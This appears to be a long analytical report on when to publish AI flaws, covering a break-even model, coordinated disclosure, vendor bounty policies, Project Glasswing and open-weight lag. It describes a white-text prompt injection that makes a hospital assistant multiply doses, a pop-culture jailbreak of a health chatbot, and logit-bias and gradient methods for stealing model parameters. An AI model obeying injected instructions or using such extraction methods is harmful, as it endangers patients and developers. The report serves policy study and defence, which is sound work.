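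Whether a publication helps attackers more than defenders depends partly on who would have obtained the knowledge anyway and who can use it. The attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Which attackers those are depends on what researchers publish. An original insight helps experts who were close to finding it themselves, code helps people with less skill, and trained weights help people who cannot pay for the training.

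Defenders gain from publication only if a good fix exists and they can distribute it. A software company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. He had no simple and complete fix to offer except giving up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

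Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI misuse to resemble the locks more often than the software. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Engineers cannot patch that habit, and few people would want to give it up. Tools that detect AI output may not solve the problem either. Grover is a model that writes fake news articles, and its developers found that once a detector had filtered its output, the articles that got through were harder to detect. An attacker with a copy of the detector could therefore use it to pick out the most convincing fakes.

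Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, but they don't estimate that fraction. They set aside the economic and scientific benefits of publication, so their conclusion is not enough to decide whether to publish. They write mainly about research that makes a new kind of misuse possible, such as work on voice generators. A flaw in a deployed AI system is more like a software flaw because the developer can change the product, though how similar it is depends on how well the repair works.

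### What the history of computer security implies

Hall and colleagues are more optimistic about openness. They grant that hiding a design can make an attacker's work harder, but they argue that relying on secrecy can give a company a false sense of security and that secrecy weakens systems over time. Security researchers gradually learned to state what a system does not protect against, invite outsiders to attack it, and publish the results after allowing time for repairs. They think AI is at an earlier stage of the same history. Many AI companies' terms of service forbid or discourage searching for flaws, and some developers have been hostile to researchers who searched anyway.

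Their most instructive case is anonymised data. Companies and public bodies used to publish census records and film-viewing histories with the names removed. Experts voiced doubts, but practice changed only when researchers identified real people in the data. Nobody could withdraw the published records or find a perfect method of anonymisation, but organisations now seem less willing to release such data. Publishing an attack can therefore help even when no fix exists, if people can stop relying on the broken defence. A hospital that learns of the white-text attack can stop its assistant from reading outside letters that same day, even if the developer never finds a fix.

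Hall and colleagues also report an objection from Sam Marks, who draws on a comparison by Jeff Kaufman to ask whether AI is more like biosecurity than computer security, because flaws in both AI and biosecurity are hard to fix. Shevlane and Dafoe show why this matters with an example from biology, where research that helps someone make a virus does little for defenders if nobody can develop a vaccine. Hall and colleagues do not rebut the objection. On misuse, they point to encrypted messaging, which security researchers have defended because the function that hides criminals also protects dissidents. They call the parallel limited, and it is, because a prompt that gets poison recipes out of a chatbot protects nobody.

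The historical evidence is also limited. Hall and colleagues write that much of the security community's approach lies in "folklore and institutional memory", and they do not measure how much harm openness prevented. They cite security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix it promptly. Their argument for openness is persuasive for designs, test methods and governance, where many readers can spot mistakes and few can do damage. It is much weaker for publishing a working attack on a flaw that nobody can fully repair.

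### A break-even calculation

Swire's high and low rankings do not show how good a repair must be for publishing a flaw to help defenders more than attackers. A small model with invented numbers can illustrate this threshold. Let *q* be the chance that attackers find a flaw unaided, *g* the share of systems that defenders fix if the flaw stays secret, and *f* the share they fix if someone publishes it. The loss is the share of systems that attackers can harm.

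If the flaw stays secret, attackers find it with probability *q* and can then harm the 1 − *g* of systems that remain unfixed, so the expected loss is *q*(1 − *g*). If publication informs every attacker, they can harm the remaining 1 − *f*. Publication therefore lowers the expected loss when

1 − *f* < *q*(1 − *g*)

With *q* = 0.3 and *g* = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.27, so publication pays only if *f* exceeds 0.73. Defenders must fix almost three-quarters of all systems just to break even, because attackers would probably not have found the flaw by themselves. Other values give very different answers:

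| Chance that attackers find the flaw (*q*) | Share fixed in secret (*g*) | Publication pays if *f* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.955 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.73 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

If attackers are certain to find a flaw, publishing it is better than keeping it secret whenever publication leads to more repairs. This helps explain why software experts favour openness. Shevlane and Dafoe note that software flaws are fairly easy to find and that patches spread quickly, so *q* and *f* are both high. Secrecy is better for a flaw that is hard to find and has only a poor repair.

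Publication rarely informs every attacker. Let *r* be the chance that it gives usable knowledge to attackers who would not have found the flaw. They then have the knowledge with probability *q* + (1 − *q*)*r*, and publication pays when

(*q* + (1 − *q*)*r*)(1 − *f*) < *q*(1 − *g*)

With *q* = 0.3 and *g* = 0.1 as before, the break-even value of *f* falls from 0.73 to about 0.58 if *r* is 0.5, and to 0.27 if *r* is 0.1. So a warning that most attackers cannot use is much easier to justify than instructions for an attack.

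The model leaves out time, although the days between publication and repair are often the most dangerous. It gives all systems equal weight, but a hospital's assistant matters more than a toy. It also omits what other engineers learn from a published flaw when they build the next system, and it holds *g* fixed, although a developer may work harder on a repair if it expects publication. The last two simplifications make the model too favourable to secrecy.

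Nobody can observe *q*, because attackers do not announce what they know, so the estimate depends on who makes it. A developer that wants to avoid embarrassment has a strong incentive to assume that *q* is low. Swire's follow-up article, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, distinguishes the security motive for secrecy from the wish to beat competitors. In practice, an outsider who hears "security reasons" cannot easily tell which motive applies.

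### Flaws that developers cannot fully repair

Software patches often remove a flaw completely, but further training may only make attacks on a model less likely to succeed, so *f* depends on how well the repair works as well as on how many systems receive it. Suppose 90% of systems receive new training that stops 60% of the attacks. Then *f* is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which is below the threshold of 0.73, so publication fails the test even though most systems received the repair. With the same coverage, the repair would have to stop more than 81% of attacks.

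Several models may also share a flaw, for example because their developers used similar training methods. If ten equally popular models share a flaw, and one developer discovers it and quietly repairs its own model, then *g* = 0.1. With *q* = 0.3, publication is better than silence only if at least eight of the ten developers then repair their models. A private warning to all ten would be better than either, provided that it does not leak and that someone knows whom to warn.

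For open-weight models, publication can help either attackers or defenders more. If people run 30% of all copies on their own machines and never update them, *f* cannot exceed 0.7, which is too low for publication to favor defenders when *q* is 0.3. But anyone who has the weights can also search for flaws indefinitely without being observed. If that raises *q* to 0.9, publication helps defenders more once *f* exceeds 0.19.

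The analysis so far covers attacks on people who use a model, such as the patients of a hospital that has not updated its assistant. But someone who wants a model's help to do harm can choose which copy to use. If a published prompt extracts dangerous instructions from one capable open-weight model, that person will download the old version, no matter how many owners have fixed their copies. In that case, the share of systems fixed and the break-even value of *f* hardly matter.

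### Open weights and the length of the delay

Releasing weights is the most complete disclosure a developer can make about a model, and it is irreversible. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, notes that the developer can no longer monitor use, ban users, improve the safeguards on existing copies or withdraw the model. Anyone with the weights can often easily undo the model's trained refusals. In return, a hospital could run the model on its own machines without sending patient data to the developer, and rely on it not to change without notice.

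A developer that withholds its weights only delays the spread of a capability, because others will release open-weight models with the same capability. AISI estimated this delay for cyberattacks by testing two leading open-weight models and finding earlier closed models with similar results. It found a delay of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in its tests of models released between January and September 2025.

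The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. AISI also ran the models on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On these networks, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the strongest closed models even when it was new, so its lag on this kind of attack is longer than the headline range.

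The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At list prices, a full attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The safeguards hardly hindered AISI, which repeated its request when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses first. Suppose defenders repair 10% of the remaining weak systems each month. They would have repaired 34% after four months and 52% after seven, compared with 47% to 65% under the earlier lag of six to ten months. Withholding information is therefore close to useless unless defenders work hard during the delay rather than treating it as permanent protection. When capable open-weight models arrive, attackers will also find more flaws without published information, which raises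 *q* in the break-even model and makes old secrets much less valuable.

The estimate may not hold for the newest abilities. AISI warns that it does not predict when open-weight models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models of April 2026 that made unusually large advances. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports on a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, in which the open-weight Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks. Kimi K3 also did not refuse to help with attacks. The delay before open-weight models catch up could be longer for the most dangerous skills, but defenders cannot count on safeguards when it ends. AISI tested only cyber abilities, so the estimate does not show how long withholding would delay other dangerous uses, such as help with biological weapons.

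Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument that a developer can release its own weights because someone else will soon publish something similar. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make, because if every developer relied on this argument, the short lag before others publish would disappear.

### What to publish and what to restrict

*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system card that also lists known hazards and the fixes made in each version. To keep the card from helping attackers, the paper recommends that developers publish a system's design, evaluation methods, governance and general hazards, but share attack prompts, filter thresholds and instructions for bypassing safeguards only through trusted channels.

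The table sorts this information by how much work it would save an attacker:

| Information | What outsiders gain | What an attacker gains | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who approves a release | They know who is responsible | Almost nothing | Everyone |
| Test methods and overall results | They can judge the developer's claims | Some idea of what the developer did not test | Everyone |
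| System design and general hazards | They can decide where to use the system | Hints about where to look | Everyone |
| Filter settings, such as the score at which a filter blocks a request | They can check that the filter works as described | Help in writing requests that just get through | Assessors and regulators |
| Exact prompts that defeat the safeguards | They can reproduce the flaw | A working attack that needs no skill | Developers who can repair the flaw, and trusted assessors |

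Secrecy is less valuable for filter settings than for attack prompts. A developer can change a threshold after it leaks, and a patient attacker can estimate it without a leak by sending many requests and noting which ones the filter blocks.

Leaving out exact prompts can reduce the expected loss even if defenders then fix fewer systems. In the earlier example, with *q* = 0.3 and *g* = 0.1, secrecy gives an expected loss of 0.27. If publishing the exact prompts reveals the flaw to every attacker and leads defenders to fix 80% of systems, the loss is 0.20. If a general warning instead reveals the flaw to only a tenth of the attackers who would otherwise have missed it, and defenders fix 60% of systems, the loss is 0.37 × 0.4, or about 0.15. But if defenders fix only 40% of systems after the warning, the loss is about 0.22, and publishing the exact prompts would have been better.

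For language models, however, a general hazard is hard to separate from the details of an exploit. In a fictional example from Sidhpurwala and colleagues, users trick a health chatbot into giving dangerous advice by framing medical questions around celebrity wellness trends. The developer repairs the system and updates its public card, naming the hazard "Model safety bypass via social/pop-culture framing". That name describes nearly the whole attack, whereas exploiting a software flaw from a one-line description usually takes skilled work.

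The fictional developer publishes the card only after the repair, but the repair is incomplete, so the card could still help attackers. The developer has made a filter more sensitive to celebrity names and pop-culture jargon, and added an instruction to refer questions about wellness trends to a doctor. An attacker who reads the card could try the same trick with a footballer's training diet. It would be safer to tell the public that earlier versions could give dangerous medical advice and when the developer repaired them, and to describe the trick only to other developers of medical chatbots.

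## How flaws in AI systems are reported and made public

A developer that wants to warn others about a flaw before it becomes public needs to know whom to warn and how long to wait. Software engineers handle this through coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the people who can fix it, then publishes it after a fix or a deadline. This works best when one company owns the faulty code, can repair it and can show that the repair works, but a flaw in a model's behaviour may meet none of these conditions.

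### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

Suppose a doctor discovers that white text in a referral letter can make the hospital's AI assistant multiply doses by ten. The model's output varies between runs, so she has to report how often the failure occurs, such as 5 wrong doses in 100 attempts, along with the model version and the exact letter. For an ordinary software bug, she could usually just list the steps that cause it, and anyone who followed them would see the same failure.

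The doctor then needs to find someone to report the flaw to. The hospital bought the assistant from a software company, which built it on another developer's model and uses a third company's program to turn letters into text. All three could reduce the risk. The program could discard invisible text, the software company could require a pharmacist's approval for high doses, and the developer could train the model to ignore instructions in letters. Each company could also plausibly tell the doctor to contact one of the others. Responsibility for an ordinary bug is clearer because the bug is usually in one company's code.

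Whoever receives the report has to triage it by checking that the flaw is real and judging how serious it is. If the letter produces a wrong dose 5% of the time, an engineer who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing no wrong dose (0.95^10), and may close the report as impossible to reproduce. An engineer who does see the failure may still not accept it as a flaw, since language models often make mistakes.

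After fixing a bug in ordinary code, an engineer repeats the steps in the report to check the fix and adds them to the tests that run before each release. But if a developer retrains a model and tries the doctor's letter again, it learns only whether the model now resists that wording. There is no agreed number of rewordings that a repaired model must withstand. A developer can set its own test, as Anthropic (2024) did when it offered up to $15,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, defined as one that gets the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. Asking the same questions after a repair could show whether it had worked, at least against that jailbreak.

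By convention, software researchers publish a flaw 90 days after reporting it to the vendor, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The deadline pushes the vendor to fix the flaw, and the wait after a patch gives users time to install it. Users of a hosted model have nothing to install, and the developer may reduce the failure rate for months without ever being able to say the flaw is fixed. Publishing at the deadline would give attackers a prompt that still sometimes works, but without a deadline the developer has less reason to hurry. On HackerOne, a platform that runs reward programmes for such reports, Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish flaws in its services. It asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it gives written permission.

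The doctor's letter may also work on other developers' models. Engineers can often look up which products contain a faulty piece of code, but they have to test each model to find out whether it shares a weakness. Boucher and colleagues ran into this problem when they told several companies that invisible characters could mislead their language software. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) reports that the researchers received little response and that most of the companies made no repair at the time.

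### What AI vendors accept

Piao and colleagues studied the reporting policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They took the companies from lists kept by the analyst firm Gartner and found 168 policies or contact notices by searching company websites and bounty platforms. They sorted the text into 15 standard elements, such as scope, rewards and legal protection. Only 48 vendors mentioned AI flaws. The researchers divided what these vendors wrote about AI into 422 passages. Two researchers independently coded a random 100 of these with high agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), and one researcher coded the rest.

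Ninety-six vendors, or 36%, had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities of any kind. The table shows how often policies that mention AI accept or exclude some common kinds of flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
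| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

At most 14 of the 264 vendors, about 5%, therefore explicitly accepted reports of harmful output, jailbreaks or hallucination. The true number is lower if any vendor accepted more than one of these. The doctor's white text is a prompt injection, so she has a fair chance of finding a vendor that accepts such reports. A nurse who sees the assistant give a child the adult dose, with no attacker involved, would have much more trouble finding one.

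Eight vendors excluded flaws with no demonstrable impact, seven excluded behaviour they considered normal for a model, and five excluded failures that nobody could reproduce consistently. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that a complete fix may be impossible. It sends reports of abuse risks to a separate programme. A scheme that pays for repairable defects has some reason to exclude jailbreaks, but a jailbreak can also harm people outside the user's session, for example if the user extracts a poison recipe and uses it on someone else.

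The exclusions are also poorly matched to the problems that occur in practice. Piao and colleagues linked 320 incidents in a public database to vendors in their sample, and most of these incidents involved harmful content rather than technical attacks.

The study covers written policies, so it does not show how vendors treat actual reports. A further 115 vendors neither welcomed nor excluded reports of AI flaws and might accept them. The data end in August 2025, and policies were changing quickly. At least twenty vendors revised their rules on AI in 2024, and thirteen of them added AI flaws to what they accept.

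### Legal protection and shared channels

People who test a deployed system may break its terms of service, and fear of a lawsuit can keep them from reporting flaws. A safe harbour is a vendor's promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mention AI flaws and 18% of those that do not. Only about one in five of all the vendors sampled, including those with no policy, offered this protection.

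*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for flaw reports, designed for quick triage, and coordination centres for flaws that affect many developers at once. It also proposes that companies that provide general-purpose AI accept reports of a broad range of flaws and offer safe harbours.

A safe harbour needs limits because an attacker could claim to be a tester. Longpre and colleagues propose pairing the standard form with rules of engagement, which tell researchers in advance what they may do. Such rules could let the doctor try white text on invented patients but forbid her to put it in a real patient's letter.

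A coordination centre would save the doctor from having to find every developer whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* likewise called for developers to tell one another about significant risks and the measures against them. But each recipient may leak the report. If ten developers each have an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. That risk is hard to justify if most recipients would not act on the warning.

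### Tracking hazards

Once someone has reported a flaw, others need to know whether it affects the product they use. Sidhpurwala and colleagues start from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which software engineers already use. It gives a publicly disclosed flaw a number that ties it to a particular body of code. A hospital can run a scanner that matches these numbers against its software, and a severity score helps its staff decide what to repair first.

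One proposal would keep the existing disclosure system for security flaws in AI. Whoever finds a flaw would first report it in confidence to the model's provider, which would triage the report under a public policy. If the provider recognises a security flaw, it would assign or request a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. If it refuses, the finder could apply to the CVE programme directly. The provider would also publish statements on whether its models contain known flaws.

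Safety hazards are harder to track than security flaws, partly because developers do not agree on how to classify them. Sidhpurwala and colleagues want developers to handle hazards through a separate process parallel to the one for security flaws, with the two teams exchanging information. They also say that anyone should be able to use, contribute to and extend a shared classification of hazards, and that it should leave out the harmful answers themselves, which attackers could study to get past filters. The model card and independent panel described earlier would settle whether a disputed report counts.

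A shared classification would let the hospital check whether its version of the assistant has a known problem with children's doses. To judge the risk, the hospital also needs the attack's success rate and a description of the test, which are more useful than knowing only whether the flaw is present. If retraining reduces the doctor's attack from 5 successes in 100 attempts to 1, the flaw is still present, but the hospital is considerably safer.

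### Project Glasswing

Even when a flaw is in ordinary code, with a known owner and a clear test of the fix, coordinated disclosure can fail because too few people are available to repair it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that the company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Attackers could also use such a model, so Anthropic limited access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company extended access to about 150 more organisations in June.

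The partners' agreements at first contained confidentiality terms. Quartz (2026) reports that the partners had asked for these because they feared exposing sensitive findings and being targeted by attackers if their involvement became known. Lawmakers and others objected that smaller organisations would be at a disadvantage without the findings. In May Anthropic changed the terms. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that partners could now share findings with other companies, governments, the media and the public. Sharing was optional, and partners still had to follow the norms of responsible disclosure.

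Anthropic published hashes for flaws that it found itself in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse. A hash is a short string calculated from a document. Nobody can feasibly recover the document from its hash or write a different document with the same hash. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company writes up each flaw and lists only the write-up's hash in a public ledger. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic publishes the write-up, and anyone can recalculate the hash to check that the text is the same.

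A matching hash proves that Anthropic had written the text by the time the hash became public. It does not prove that the flaw is real or serious, and it gives defenders no warning. The ledger's dates are weaker evidence, because they come from Anthropic's records and can be earlier than the hash.

There are far fewer fixes than findings. The May figures below come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026) and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a mailing-list post that quotes the company's count. The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

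| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found in open-source software | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a patch | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers, often volunteers, look after open-source projects. In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers already had more reports than they could handle, with some asking Anthropic to slow down. By November, the first reason was much weaker. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover only 39% of those flaws more than five months later. The true share could be somewhat higher, because Anthropic later removed duplicates from its totals and may have missed some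 patches.

Who owns the code makes a large difference to how quickly flaws are fixed. Anthropic reports that companies using its Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and attributes the speed largely to their working on their own code. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 flaws in one release while testing Mythos Preview. It had earlier encouraged Anthropic to send findings in bulk without checking each one first. A volunteer may not have time to read a bulk report like that.

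The quality of the reports is also in dispute. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of the findings and confirmed 94% as real, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly to maintainers, mostly without this check. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the ledger in September for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity also found only 202 fixed flaws in the ledger, while the dashboard showed 421.

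Bruce Schneier complained in May that Anthropic was withholding details and asking for trust (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). The ledger partly addresses this complaint, but it covers only Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software. Partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to an Anthropic survey of some partners reported in CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

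### Shorter deadlines

Anthropic has not kept strictly to its 90-day deadline. In June, VulnCheck counted ten flaws that were still secret after the deadline. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that in November Anthropic was giving maintainers 30 extra days on overdue serious flaws.

Anthropic nevertheless decided to shorten the deadline. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for others. The company argues that models now help to write fixes, and that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. In the break-even model, this means that *q*, the chance that attackers find the flaw unaided, has risen. Garrity's data give the argument some support because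 someone had patched 18 of the revealed flaws before Anthropic reported them. Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in software, plans to reach 30 days in January 2028.

The security researcher Marcus Hutchins objects, in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, that maintainers will "burn out and give up". At the current rate of repair, a strict 30-day deadline would make many flaws public before anyone had fixed them. Anthropic allows a 14-day extension for maintainers who are making progress, and tries to agree on a manageable pace before it sends a project many reports. The deadline's effect will depend on how often Anthropic makes exceptions. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) sets no deadline by default, which puts less pressure on maintainers but is risky if attackers are likely to find the same flaws.

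### Z.ai's ledger

When the Chinese developer Z.ai launched its model GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it objected to restricted access, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that Z.ai planned to release the model publicly about two weeks later but keep the most sensitive functions for verified users.

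Z.ai claimed to have found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, 1,097 of them of medium to high severity (SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026)). It opened a public ledger to track them. At launch, 53 of the flaws were public and the rest were under embargo, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 might therefore be able to find some of the embargoed flaws before the projects' maintainers fixed them.

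Z.ai later took the ledger down and now says on its website that it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. Homeland Security Newswire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* infers that the government may have stopped the company from publishing. China does regulate how companies disclose vulnerabilities, but the article gives no direct evidence of an order to Z.ai.

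Z.ai had said that the ledger listed only flaws that were already public. If so, removing it hid no flaws from attackers. State databases may still warn defenders, but outsiders cannot count how many of the 2,436 flaws have a fix unless the entries show which flaws Z.ai found. Garrity could find the mismatches in Anthropic's figures because Anthropic had left its ledger online.

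## What a model's outputs reveal to people who want to copy or attack it

Developers choose what to write in a ledger or a system card, but every answer their model gives also reveals information about it. Suppose the hospital's assistant recommends 5 mg. The developer could also show the nurse the probabilities of other doses, the parts of the patient's record that most affected the answer, or the model's reasoning text. All of these would help her decide whether to trust the dose. But someone who collects enough of these outputs may be able to work out part of the model's design, copy its abilities, or find out whose records the developer used for training.

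### Output probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Software sends requests to a hosted model through an interface called an API, and many APIs will return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. A hospital could use these probabilities to send uncertain doses to a pharmacist, since a dose with a probability of 0.4 looks the same on the screen as one with 0.98.

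To produce the scores, the model first condenses the text it has read into a list of *d* numbers, the hidden vector *h*. It then multiplies *h* by a fixed matrix *W*, which has one row for each token and *d* columns:

scores = *Wh*

A language model's vocabulary is usually much larger than its hidden size, *d*. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) uses 100,000 tokens and *d* = 4,096 as typical figures for a model like OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. Such a model computes its 100,000 scores, one for each token, from only 4,096 numbers, so all the lists of scores it can produce lie in a 4,096-dimensional space. An outsider who collects enough lists can measure that dimension.

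A toy model with five words and *d* = 2 shows how. Let the hidden vector be (*a*, *b*), and let *W* produce the scores *a*, *b*, *a* + *b*, 2*a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. The outsider does not know these formulas and sees only the scores for three prompts:

| Prompt | "one" | "two" | "five" | "ten" | "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| C | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

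In every column, C equals B minus A. Any further prompt will also give some combination of A and B, so the outsider can conclude that *d* is 2. If *d* were 3, the third list would almost never be a combination of the first two.

The outsider has also recovered most of the information in *W*, because lists A and B, written as two columns, equal *W* multiplied by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix. The outsider can use these lists to fill in missing scores. If "one" scores 4 and "two" scores 3 on a new prompt, the prompt's list must be A + B, so the other three scores are 7, 11 and 1.

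Rounding errors in a real model keep the lists from ever combining exactly. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, therefore measured how much the lists varied in each independent direction and counted the directions before the variation dropped sharply. Their count was within one of the true *d* for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they counted 757 instead of 768 because the model in effect uses only 757 dimensions.

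Commercial APIs did not return complete lists of scores, but OpenAI's returned the scores of the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues added the same large bias to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five beside the token that was already most likely. They then subtracted the bias to get the four original scores relative to that token's score. At four tokens per request, a full list for a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 requests.

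OpenAI gave permission for the attack on five of its models and confirmed that the researchers had found the right *d* for each.

| OpenAI model | *d* | Cost of finding *d* | Cost of recovering the last layer (*W*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
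| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish *d* for the gpt-3.5-turbo models. Finlayson and colleagues independently discovered the same weakness and published an estimate of *d* for gpt-3.5-turbo, 4,096. In the break-even model, *q* was high, so keeping the flaw secret would have gained little.

After a private warning, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Most of the available defences take something away from users. A developer can remove the bias setting, but programmers use it to restrict a model's output to permitted words. Forbidding requests that combine the bias setting with probabilities makes the attack about ten times more expensive but doesn't stop it. The developer can also pad the last layer so that the model appears wider than it is, but this would mislead an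 honest auditor as well as an attacker.

*Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) reports that major models no longer accept the specific requests used in 2024. Probabilities still leak other information. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models give scores for the top 20 tokens, and these scores can be used to predict, better than chance, details of the input that the user didn't ask about. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses probabilities to recover hidden prompts, such as a developer's standing instructions to the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover anything beyond the last layer, but *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) shows that the same kind of data can reveal a narrow layer beneath it.

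Finlayson and colleagues would rather keep the leak, because the space in which a model's scores lie works as a signature that changes when the developer changes the model. A hospital could use this signature to check whether the developer had replaced the model without notice, or whether a company was selling someone else's open model as its own. Carlini and colleagues concede that knowing the last layer has no immediate practical consequences, so hiding *d* mostly protects a trade secret, and users lose an independent check on what they are buying. There is a better case for restricting probabilities when they expose a hidden prompt, which may contain a hospital's confidential rules.

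### Explanations of decisions

Many explanation methods use the gradient, which shows how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. Suppose a hospital scores the risk that a patient will be readmitted as 0.3 × age + 1.2 × previous admissions + 2 × abnormal kidney tests. The gradient is (0.3, 1.2, 2) for every patient, so a single explanation reveals the whole model. Without explanations, an outsider would need three patients' scores to solve for the three weights.

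*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extends this result to a neural network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit switches on or off at a boundary, and the gradient stays constant between boundaries. The algorithm searches along a line through the input space for points where the gradient jumps. Each jump gives the weights of the unit that switched, apart from their sign, and the algorithm then solves linear equations to find the signs. For *m* hidden units and *n* inputs, the number of queries grows roughly as *m* log *m*, whereas with predictions alone it grows at least as fast as *mn*.

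They also trained copies of image classifiers, some from predictions alone and some from predictions with gradients. The copy of a network that reads handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without. For the same type of network trained on small photographs, it took 100 queries instead of 10,000. Gradients helped even when the researchers had no suitable images and sent the digit classifier random noise. Ten queries with gradients then gave 84% accuracy, while 10,000 without gave 71%.

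The advantage was only about tenfold for two larger networks, and it nearly disappeared when the researchers copied one of them using the other's design. The experiments therefore do not show how quickly someone could copy a large language model using its explanations. But many hospitals, banks and courts use small models, which are the easiest to copy. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that use explanations, describes a later method, MEGEX, that uses gradient explanations to train a copy without any of the original data.

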